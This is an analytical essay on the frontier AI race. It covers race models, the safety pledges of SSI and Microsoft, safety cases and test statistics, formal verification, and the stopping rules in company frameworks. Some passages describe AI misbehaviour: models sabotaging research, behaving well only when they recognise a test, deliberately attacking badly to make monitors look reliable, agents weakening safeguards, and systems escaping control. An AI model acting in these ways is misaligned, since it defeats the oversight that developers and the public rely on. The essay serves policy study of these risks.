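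The argument also assumes that researchers must belong to a company that builds frontier models. Insiders currently have large advantages because they can watch a model during training, examine its internals and run expensive experiments on it. But if embedded evaluators get the same access, outsiders could do much of this research without adding another competitor. They still couldn't decide how to train the next model, which is probably the better reason for a safety-minded person to work at the company.

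### Lives lost to delay

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. If superintelligence would likewise make other diseases curable, then more people will die of them for every year that companies wait.

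About 60 million people die each year, out of some 8 billion alive. If superintelligence prevented every one of these deaths from the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would result in about 60 million more deaths. But cutting the chance that AI kills everyone by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, even counting only people alive today. So a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced that chance by more than three quarters of a percentage point.

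Someone who puts the whole risk at 0.1% should therefore want to go quickly, since any delay would do more harm than good, while someone who puts it at 10% or more and thinks extra time helps should want to wait. Without doing this arithmetic, Carlsmith similarly thinks that even an entirely selfish person would probably do better if superintelligence came at least a few years later. Amodei thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, so by his own estimate some delay would probably save lives.

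He answers that a company that simply declines to build the technology may leave it to authoritarian states. Waiting improves safety only if the others wait too, or if the company that waits can use the time before they catch up. For people who fear superintelligence, whether its benefits are a reason to build it therefore depends on what rivals would do.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how competition affects safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

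A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by D, and suppose the leader chooses safety s. The rival can hold back and let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e) to it. Or it can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just below s − D, which is worth about s − D. It will hold back as long as

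s − D ≤ s(1 − e),

which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants its AI to work, so it takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the rival to overtake. It therefore chooses a safety level of D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1. This matches the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give for the case in which every team knows every other team's capability. For a lead of 0.2, the results are:

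| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety level (D/e) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

The leader has the same skill and the same lead in every row. Only the enmity between the teams changes, meaning how much they mind losing to each other, and this takes the chance of disaster from 80% to zero. If the teams are level (D is 0), any enmity at all makes disaster certain.

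Adding teams raises the risk of disaster in this version of the model, because a rival is more likely to be close behind the leader. If enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the paper's general formula gives an average disaster risk of two in three for two teams and five in six for five. The teams lose out too. With two teams, the payoff formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives each an expected value of one sixth, a third of what they would get if both took full precautions.

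In the model, a newcomer can also make disaster less likely, but only if it leads by more than the previous leader did. Suppose that enmity is 0.5, the leader's capability is 0.5 and its rival's is 0.3. The leader is ahead by 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If a newcomer arrives with a capability of 0.4, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If it arrives with 0.8, it leads by 0.3 and the chance falls to 40%. The newcomer therefore needs a capability above 0.7 to reduce the risk. The narrow gaps between American companies look more like the first case, in which the newcomer increases the risk.

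A defender of Anthropic could fairly reply that the model leaves out what makes Anthropic different. In the model, all teams are equally careful by nature, so any of them would choose the same level of safety in the leader's position. Safety techniques don't spread between teams, so there can be no Race to the Top. Each team chooses only once, knows exactly how dangerous its choice is, and can't make an agreement or wait for a government to step in. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several of these simplifications, including that enmity is the same among all teams and that the model doesn't show the race developing over time.

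The results change substantially when companies can respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses two profit-seeking firms that can speed up or slow down at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm's technology outpaces it. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, constant racing is no longer stable and the firms can hold each other to a safer pace, because a disaster would end both firms' profits. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can persist.

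The two models also differ on secrecy. In the 2013 model, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival can respond. Their assumption that firms can respond to each other seems closer to the present situation, in which companies watch each other's releases and adjust.

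Whether someone will build superintelligence anyway depends partly on how dangerous rivals believe it is, because a rival that believes the danger is great has a selfish reason to hold back. But the danger may have to be very high before holding back is in a rival's interest. In a simplified version of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two developers who always play safe earn 59 points each. One that plays unsafe against a safe rival earns 121.6 points if it escapes disaster, so playing unsafe has the higher expected score unless the chance of disaster is above about 51%. The exact threshold depends on prizes that the experimenters chose, but a large prize can clearly give developers a selfish reason to take very large risks.

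### Spending the lead

If safety depends on being ahead, a careful company might reasonably want to get as far ahead as it can and slow down later. The blogger Scott Alexander has defended such a plan, which he calls "plan C", though he would prefer a pause that everybody joins. Vitalik Buterin (2026) writes in *Contra Scott on SURA* that under this plan the good companies would accelerate, build very dangerous AI well before anyone else, work on making it safe, and release it just before less careful rivals overtook them. Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points on AI Safety*, a blog post sponsored by the company Mechanize, that precautions such as monitoring and delay are expensive, and that a company with rivals close behind can't afford them.

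Critics answer that a company will always find a reason to keep its lead. Amodei says Anthropic has already given up part of its lead. It had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. In the meantime, the only outsiders with access were a few partners that used the models to defend against cyberattacks. Amodei wrote that this "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Constantin reported.

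That was a real sacrifice, and it counts against the idea that companies never give up any of a lead. But the company mostly lost sales, since its own researchers could still use Mythos. Plan C would require it to stop making its models stronger when it had the best model in the world and the most to gain from the next one. Anthropic's decision to put off pretraining from November to January comes closer to this, though the delay is much shorter than the plan would require.

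The lead may also be too small. Amodei would like an extra year or two for alignment research. A company that is three months ahead can take at most three extra months before its rivals catch up, an eighth to a quarter of the time he would like. CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than one month available when it needs the time.

The best reply is that a month of research will achieve more by then. If AI made alignment research ten times as fast, three months would achieve what now takes two and a half years. Carlsmith lists switching to large-scale automated alignment research at the right time among the useful things a frontier company could do. But people would still have to check the results, which would limit the time saved. Carlsmith is also wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing at a crippling cost to its business.

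### A claim that every racer can make

Buterin's main objection is that plan C amounts to a much cruder plan, in which America builds the most powerful AI first so that it can dominate everyone else. Alexander sounds thoughtful and supporters of the cruder plan sound boastful, but both believe that "we are the good guys" and conclude that they should accelerate.

Suppose five companies each believe they are half as risky as the others, and each adds two percentage points to the danger by joining the race. Two points is well below the limit of 4.3 from the calculation of R, r and d, so each concludes that it should enter. If they are in fact equally risky, their entry raises the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 30%, while each thinks it has made the world safer.

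A claim can be true even if other people make it falsely. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply to Buterin in which Alexander compares his position to backing the less bad of two political parties, or to supplying arms to Ukraine while wishing there were no war. Pace offers a different comparison, in which drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the government of Mexico, and a group of citizens starts arming itself to do so first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. He asks whether the government should reward the citizens or arrest them.

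These analogies differ in two important ways. Pace's citizens are doing the same thing that makes the cartels dangerous, whereas voting for a flawed party doesn't risk killing the people who voted for the other one. Pace's comparison fits better here, since a careful company's superintelligence could also escape control. But his example also includes a government that can stop both groups, and no authority can yet stop every company that might build superintelligence. Alexander's war is closer in that respect. Until one can, the lesser evil is worth considering, though *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reasonably puts the burden of proof on whoever keeps building.

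To meet that burden, a company would need evidence that it is safer than the developers it hopes to beat. Anthropic has some. CA23 rejects Anthropic's strategy but thinks its models are obviously better behaved in everyday ways than OpenAI's. However, Amodei writes that incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, though less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The difference between the companies' current models may be real, but the argument works only if it also holds for superintelligence.

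## Can a company build only what it has shown to be safe?

A developer could avoid much of this argument by refusing to build a system until it had good evidence that the system was safe. Whether the developer was more careful than its rivals would then matter much less, because the decision to build would depend on the evidence. Two companies have promised something like this. Safe Superintelligence says it will keep safety ahead of capability, and Microsoft says it will not continue developing a system that might escape control.

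### One goal and one product

Former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. In its founding statement, the company said it had "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and that its business model insulates the work from short-term commercial pressure. It plans to advance capabilities as fast as it can while its safety "always remains ahead".

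The plan is attractive because a company with nothing to sell has no launch dates to meet and no reason to rush out a model when a rival does. But safety and capability have no common scale, so it isn't clear what keeping safety "ahead" would mean. SSI may mean that it will know how to control a system before building it, but its statement doesn't include a test for that.

Sutskever has since loosened the plan. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in November 2025 whether SSI still meant to go straight to superintelligence, he said "Maybe". He still liked being outside the "rat race" of the market. But he thought superintelligence might take a long time, and he had come to think that people can't imagine powerful AI until they see it, which is a reason to release it in stages. Even if SSI did go straight to superintelligence, he said, it would release the system gradually. He compared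 such a system to a brilliant 15-year-old who knows very little and learns each job by doing it.

SSI's promise is harder to keep if its system goes on learning after release, like the 15-year-old in that comparison. The safety evidence SSI gathers beforehand would soon be out of date, just as showing that the 15-year-old is safe does not show that the surgeon or programmer they become will be safe too.

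SSI had published no model, product or paper for outsiders to examine by November 25, 2026, although it had raised about $8 billion in all and employed roughly 50 people, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). In July, NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment in SSI and a partnership that would increase SSI's computing power tenfold, and Sutskever said the company had research "worthy of scaling up". A person briefed on the deal told Seetharaman of Reuters that the stake was worth $5 billion. NVIDIA says it got rare access to the research before it invested. That suggests the research is promising, but assessing research as an investment is different from assessing its safety.

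### Humanist superintelligence

Microsoft, by contrast, already has plenty of products and revenue. It formed a superintelligence team in November 2025 under Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he explained that the team's purpose is to build systems that work on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis or clean energy, have "real restrictions on autonomy", and always remain subordinate to people. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that the company would accept less than the maximum capability in exchange for control.

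In Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025), Suleyman also pledged that Microsoft would not continue developing a system with "the potential to run away from us". In the same interview he called containment and alignment "red lines" for releasing superintelligent tools, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*. The pledge about development is much stronger, because it also covers systems that are never released.

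Restricting a system to one domain would make its safety easier to show. A program that can only name diseases and order tests has a limited set of outputs, and doctors can check them. But Microsoft's own example, a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO, got its best results in 2025 by coordinating a general-purpose model, OpenAI's o3. The system was used only for diagnosis, but o3 could also write software or plan a cyberattack. Suleyman also looks forward in his essay to an AI companion for everyone that helps people learn, act and be productive, which is not a narrow domain.

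The team's later work has the same ambiguity. By August 2026 Ali Farhadi was leading the team, and Foley (2026) described him in *Microsoft 2.5* as building the company's own frontier models and tuning them for specific industries. Tuning a general model for hospitals doesn't remove its other capabilities. In November, Abhijith M B (2026) reported in *Really, really nervous* that Suleyman considers AI that improves AI a dangerous capability, even as Microsoft races towards the frontier.

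None of this breaks the pledge, because Microsoft has not said that any of its systems might run away. Suleyman told Axios (*Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, 2025) that the team would need "a good year or two" to produce frontier models, so the pledge has had little time to constrain the company. But Suleyman also writes that nobody he has met can explain how to guarantee that superintelligence is safe. If he's right, any general superintelligence has the potential to run away. A literal reading of the pledge would then forbid Microsoft to build one, though a looser reading forbids only systems that Microsoft has already judged to be dangerous.

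### How a safety case works

An AI company could make a safety case, as operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long had to do. A safety case starts with one claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until each rests on evidence that somebody can check.

Take the claim "this model will not sabotage the research it is used for". It is too vague to support as it stands, so the developer first has to say which model, which research, for how long and what counts as sabotage. For example, it might mean that over the next three months, no coding agent will deliberately corrupt a safety experiment in a way that changes a decision about training. The developer can then divide the claim into four:

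| Sub-claim | Evidence | Can developers support it today? |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not try to sabotage research | Tests that tempt it to, study of its internals, records of real work | Weakly, because a model can behave well only when it suspects a test |
| If it tried, it could not do serious harm unnoticed | Trials in which testers tell it to sabotage work as cleverly as it can | For weak models, but less and less as models improve |
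| Monitors would catch an attempt in time | Attacks on the monitors by a skilled team | Partly, for kinds of attack the team has thought of |
| The model works only under the conditions the case assumes | Access logs, permission checks, surprise inspections | Largely, if the company's security is good |

The last sub-claim is always necessary, since monitoring is no use if an agent can switch it off. OpenAI has disclosed that two of its agents had weakened safeguards, so companies can't assume that this sub-claim holds. Any one of the first three sub-claims would be enough if the developer could be certain of it. The developer combines them because it can't be certain of any.

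Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model will attempt sabotage, and a 5% chance that the monitors would miss it. If the two failures are unrelated, the risk of undetected sabotage is 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. But they are probably related, because a model devious enough to hide its intentions from alignment tests may also be good at fooling monitors. If the monitors would miss 60% of such a model's attempts, the risk is 0.6%, twelve times as high.

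Developers have begun to write arguments of this kind. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) works through the example of an agent that might leak a company's data. The evidence comes from a red team, testers who deliberately make the agent try to leak the data. The argument depends on showing that the red team drew out the agent's full ability, that the safeguards work as well in real use as in the trials, and that the developer extrapolated cautiously from the trials to real use.

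In its 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic judged the danger from the models it had then deployed, chiefly Claude Opus 4, to be very low but not negligible. It relied on evidence that the models had no consistent harmful goals, and on their limited ability to pursue such goals unnoticed. It reached much the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The argument from limited ability is weakening fastest. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, it would be difficult to argue that OpenAI's models can't do serious harm.

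### Thirty thousand clean trials

Much of the evidence in a safety case consists of tests that a model passed, and the number of tests limits how much they can show. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes all n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. For small p, the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

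| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this still allows in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

A company with thousands of agents can easily run 30,000 trials. Checking them is harder, since skilled sabotage looks like an honest mistake. If an expert needed half an hour for each trial, checking would take 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of one person's work. A single failure would raise the number of trials needed for the same bound to about 47,000. To show by testing alone that a model meets the aviation standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, a developer would need three billion hours without such a failure, which would take one copy of the model about 340,000 years.

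Safety testing assumes that a model behaves in tests as it does in real use, which may not hold if the model can tell when it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could tell records of tests from records of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for humans. Today's models are much more capable, and there is little reason to expect them to be worse at this.

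A model might sabotage one real task in ten but behave perfectly whenever it recognises a test, which it does 999 times in 1,000. It would then fail one test in 10,000. If its developer ran 3,000 trials, there would be about a three-in-four chance that all of them were clean. In that case, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the sabotage rate, when the real rate is a hundred times that. More trials would eventually expose this model, but no number of trials would expose one that recognised every test.

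Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from real work. They can also suppress the internal activity that seems to represent the model's awareness of being tested, and see whether its behaviour gets worse. Red-team trials avoid part of the problem because testers tell the model to attack and check only whether the monitors detect it. But a model could deliberately attack badly to make the monitors look more reliable than they are. These methods improve the evidence, but they don't provide a way to calculate by how much.

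### Proof instead of testing

Suleyman's essay calls for containment and alignment that are "provable", and some researchers want actual proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, describes a system with three parts. A world model predicts mathematically what the AI's actions would cause. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof anyone can check, showing that the AI's actions satisfy the specification in that world model, or at least that the probability of a violation stays below some limit.

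For an AI that controls an insulin pump, the world model would describe how a patient's blood sugar responds to insulin, the specification would set a level that blood sugar must never fall below, and the verifier would check every dose the AI might give. A proof covers every situation the model describes, including ones nobody has thought of, while testing samples only a few. It also doesn't matter whether the AI recognises a test, because the proof doesn't depend on catching it misbehaving.

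Engineers have proved useful things about real software. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) presents a proof that the core of a small operating system does what its specification says. The core had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took about 20 person-years. AI can now write long proofs that computers check, so the labour is a much smaller obstacle than it was.

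The main objection is that nobody can describe the world accurately enough to prove an AI safe. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to a mathematical description, and that no description of people, living cells or societies is accurate enough to guarantee the same result in reality. Even the seL4 proof assumed that the hardware worked correctly. To prove that an AI would never harm anyone, a developer would need a definition of harm and a model of everything that can harm a person.

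Supporters can answer that the world model can be cautious instead of exact. If engineers don't know how strongly a patient will react to insulin, they can require the proof to hold across the whole plausible range. This works well for pumps, and perhaps for power grids. It works much less well for the research example, where the same wrong line of code could be sabotage or a slip, depending on why the model wrote it. A developer could prove that an agent cannot alter the monitoring software, which would be useful. Proving that the agent's research is honest would be much harder, and most of what people care about in a general superintelligence is like honesty in this respect.

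### Who judges, and who can afford to wait?

Since no available method gives certainty, somebody has to decide when the evidence is good enough. Suleyman asks how certain people can be of keeping control, and "who makes that assessment?" At present the company mostly does. It writes the safety case, chooses the tests and decides whether it has passed. Anthropic asked METR to review its 2025 sabotage report, and METR broadly agreed with the conclusion, but it could not have ordered Anthropic to stop using the model had it disagreed. Embedded evaluators would see more but wouldn't necessarily have a veto. An aircraft maker, by contrast, can't sell a new airliner until a regulator accepts the evidence.

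A strict judge would also make developers wait, perhaps for years, and SSI would have to wait without revenue. When Patel asked how the company would make money, Sutskever said that it was concentrating on research and that the answer would "reveal itself". He argued that SSI can get by on less because its rivals spend much of their computing power on serving customers and much of their research on product features. Patel replied that OpenAI was reportedly spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. At that rate, SSI's $8 billion would last about a year and a half.

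SSI is much smaller and presumably spends much less, and FutureSearch (2026) thinks its money gives it an enormous runway. Investors have been patient so far. CTech, an Israeli business site, pointed out in July that SSI had raised billions from NVIDIA without the products, published research or sales that start-ups usually need. But Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported a month later that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. One of them, Gavin Baker, said that a model was days away. None appeared, perhaps because SSI resisted the pressure or because it had nothing ready.

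SSI would be in a difficult position if it had a system that looked like superintelligence but needed another $10 billion to find out whether it was safe. Its investors would have more to gain from a release than ever. In the same position, Microsoft could pay for the delay out of its other businesses, but it would have to explain to its shareholders why it was holding back the most valuable product it had ever made.

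## What written rules would make a company stop?

A company that waits until it has a hugely valuable model before deciding whether to stop will probably find a reason to continue. A safety framework is an attempt to make that decision earlier, while the dangerous model is still hypothetical and no launch is scheduled. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Both companies have since rewritten their frameworks and weakened their promises to stop.

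### From a threshold to a stop

The frameworks follow roughly the same steps. OpenAI's model Astra went through all of them in the summer of 2026:

1. The company names capabilities that could lead to catastrophe. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracks three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.
2. It sets a threshold for each. OpenAI has used only two levels, High and Critical, since it stopped distinguishing "low" from "medium" risk in April 2025, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported.
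3. It tests its models against the thresholds. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity.
4. It works out which safeguards a model at that level needs. For Astra these included isolated test environments, encrypted weights and monitoring of everything the model did as an agent.
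5. It holds back whatever lacks those safeguards. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that fell short, then let each piece resume once it met the new standard.

When a model crosses a threshold, the company therefore has more to do before it continues, but it has to stop only if the safeguards aren't ready, and only until they are. The third step was the most encouraging part of the Astra case because OpenAI acted when it could no longer rule out the danger, more than three weeks before it concluded that the danger was real.

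The safeguards also use a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much as the work being monitored, which is probably more than a framework purely for show would need.

### When is AI research automated?

For superintelligence, the most important threshold is automated AI research, because a company that crosses it may soon be unable to understand what its own models are building. The three main frameworks all include this capability but define it differently.

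A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it helps every researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would have in 2024. OpenAI says its agents already work as research interns, so they must be close to this level, if they haven't already reached it. The Critical level requires either an AI that is a better research scientist than any human, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

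The blog post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the second test comes too late, because seven months at five times the old speed would produce almost three years of progress. OpenAI has also not defined "several months" or a generation of progress, and self-improvement was the only tracked capability of GPT-5.5 that no outsider evaluated. The first test might be met much earlier, but OpenAI has no agreed way to recognise a superhuman research scientist, so the decision would depend on its own judgement. The post proposes a halt once models can complete half of the tasks that take a person two months, as measured by an independent body. That would be easier to check, although someone would have to set and grade such long tasks.

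The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, set two levels for models that speed up or automate AI development. A model reaches the first if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the second if it could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. Google's October report on Gemini 4 Argon suggests that the model had not reached the first level, but Google has not put a number on "substantially".

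Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, does give numbers. The company crosses the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also crosses the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation, and this seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling the rate means getting two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year makes training nine times as effective, through three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient. At double the rate, a year would make it 9 × 9, or 81, times as effective. A company could double its researchers' productivity and still fall well short of that rate.

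Anthropic has changed the definition several times. Until February 2026, it also had a lower threshold, for a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher. On February 10, Anthropic said that its newest model had not crossed that threshold, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, it dropped the threshold in version 3.0. A new category, for models in a position to commit serious sabotage, covers some of the same ground. In July, Anthropic specified that a steady overall pace would not count as crossing the remaining threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI. A steady pace is not an explosion, but excluding it means that AI could be responsible for most of Anthropic's progress without meeting this test.

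Even a numerical threshold can be hard to apply. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated that the private figures implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. METR's own estimate of the acceleration was too uncertain to show whether it was above or below 2.

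On November 10, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based its decision on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current ones. Its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, concludes that that model does not meet the threshold.

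Deciding by expectation is sensible because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it is over. In an earlier version of the same filing, Anthropic admitted that it had once noticed an acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check an expectation, and the filing doesn't name the future models or give the size or date of the acceleration Anthropic expects.

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. At this stage, it plans to attempt ambitious security research, log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems, assess its models' alignment systematically, and get better at finding ways around its own safeguards. It must also publish risk reports on all this and have an outside expert review them.

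### Who can stop what

The table lists the conditions under which each company would have to stop something. SpaceXAI's text dates from when the company was still called xAI.

| Framework | What triggers a stop | What stops | Who decides | Can the company change the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | A model passes the AI research threshold, and Anthropic is either clearly ahead or less careful than rivals who all have strong safeguards | Development and release, for as long as needed | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, if the board approves |
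| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | A model is High without adequate safeguards, or Critical before OpenAI has specified what safeguards that requires | Release at High, further development at Critical | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group; the board can overrule them | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3 (September 2025) | A model reaches a critical level without an adequate safety case | Release, and for AI research also large-scale internal use | Internal review bodies | Yes |
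| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | A model would uniquely enable a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack, and Meta can't reduce the risk | Development | Senior managers | Yes |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | A model exceeds a limit on a chosen test, such as lying half the time | Release | The company's own staff | Yes |

Meta's rule for stopping development was the plainest of the five. Meta and xAI both want to build superintelligence, but neither company's published rules had a threshold for automated AI research, the most likely way of getting there.

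OpenAI's rule for Critical models calls for a halt to further development, but only until OpenAI itself has specified adequate safeguards. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified them in 2025. When Astra came close to the threshold, OpenAI wrote the new requirements and paused only the work that didn't meet them. That may well have been the right decision for Astra, but it also shows that a company can satisfy such a rule by finishing a document, whether or not the safeguards in it are good enough.

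OpenAI's most precise rule for stopping applies to individual pieces of work. If its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. No company has a comparable rule for a whole model, with a deadline after which work stops unless someone has shown that it's safe.

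### Anthropic's promise to stop alone

The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it was about to reach the next level of danger without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research institute, confirms this reading. Version 2 kept the commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. By May 2025, the policy allowed some delay in putting the full safeguards in place, as long as Anthropic reduced the risk to an acceptable level by other means until they were ready.

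Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed the general promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its recommendations for the industry include the strong arguments for safety that it once required of itself, and the company writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

It still commits to delay in two situations, both involving a model that has passed the AI research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will have such a model soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is being careful, it will delay until it is at least as careful as they are.

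Neither situation covers a close race in which at least one company is careless. Yet Anthropic uses that situation to justify the change, and it's the most likely one because the American companies are so close together. Suppose Anthropic had such a model in January, and expected a careful rival to have one in March and a careless rival in April. Anthropic would not be far enough ahead for the first commitment to apply, and the careless rival would rule out the second. Anthropic would then have no duty to wait, even if its safeguards were poor.

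Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, as any company is, even one without a framework.

Anthropic's old promise to stop had exceptions. Versions from 2024 and 2025 allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world. Those versions still required Anthropic to stop by default, but it may now continue unless an exception applies.

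Anthropic's main reason is the one it gives for being in the race at all, that careless companies will set the pace if careful ones stop. It also has a practical reason. It says it can't yet specify which tests will show that a future model is dangerous, or which safeguards will be enough, and it found fixed lists "overly rigid". This is a good reason to replace the lists with safety arguments, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic should go ahead when it can't make such an argument.

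Mowshowitz replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the revision broke promises many people had relied on in making important decisions. This seems fair. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because it had promised to stop can't get those years back, and a promise that lasts only until it becomes hard to keep was worth less than it appeared. The best defence of the revision is that a company that would not stop alone should say so, as Anthropic did.

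The new version gives Anthropic fewer reasons to stop, but outsiders will learn more about why it continues. The company must publish a risk report every three to six months and explain whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If it decides to go ahead largely because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the decision, along with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

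### If a rival goes first

OpenAI added its own clause on rivals in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company might now release a model posing a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, and that experts were split on the new framework.

The clause lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires of itself in an area only if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, so it cannot drop them altogether. With Astra, OpenAI added safeguards instead.

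The reasoning works fairly well for misuse. If a terrorist can already get instructions for a weapon from an unguarded model, strict filters on ChatGPT prevent little harm. But the reasoning works badly for loss of control. If a rival's model escapes its developer, it is no safer for OpenAI's model to escape too, because two uncontrolled systems are worse than one. OpenAI could account for this difference by finding that weaker safeguards against loss of control would increase the overall risk. But the clause applies to self-improvement as well as to weapons, and OpenAI makes the finding itself.

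Staying more protective than the rival also requires little if the rival has hardly any protections. And if several companies had clauses like this, each could use another's lower standard to justify lowering its own. Google DeepMind wrote more vaguely in 2025 that its adoption of some measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

### Has a threshold ever stopped a model?

Thresholds have delayed work on models, but no company has announced that it abandoned a model because of one. The clearest case of delay is Astra. OpenAI suspended a significant share of its internal work on the model because of its possible Critical rating. Some of that work was still suspended on August 18, but Astra was on sale by September. A wider training pause that summer was due partly to the possible rating and partly to the Hugging Face break-in.

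Anthropic's most serious acts of restraint went beyond what its thresholds required. It withheld Mythos because of the model's hacking ability, which isn't among the four dangers for which its current policy sets thresholds. In November it put off training its next model less than three weeks after meeting the AI research threshold, but the policy did not require the delay, which Amodei presented as a voluntary step towards the laws he would like to see.

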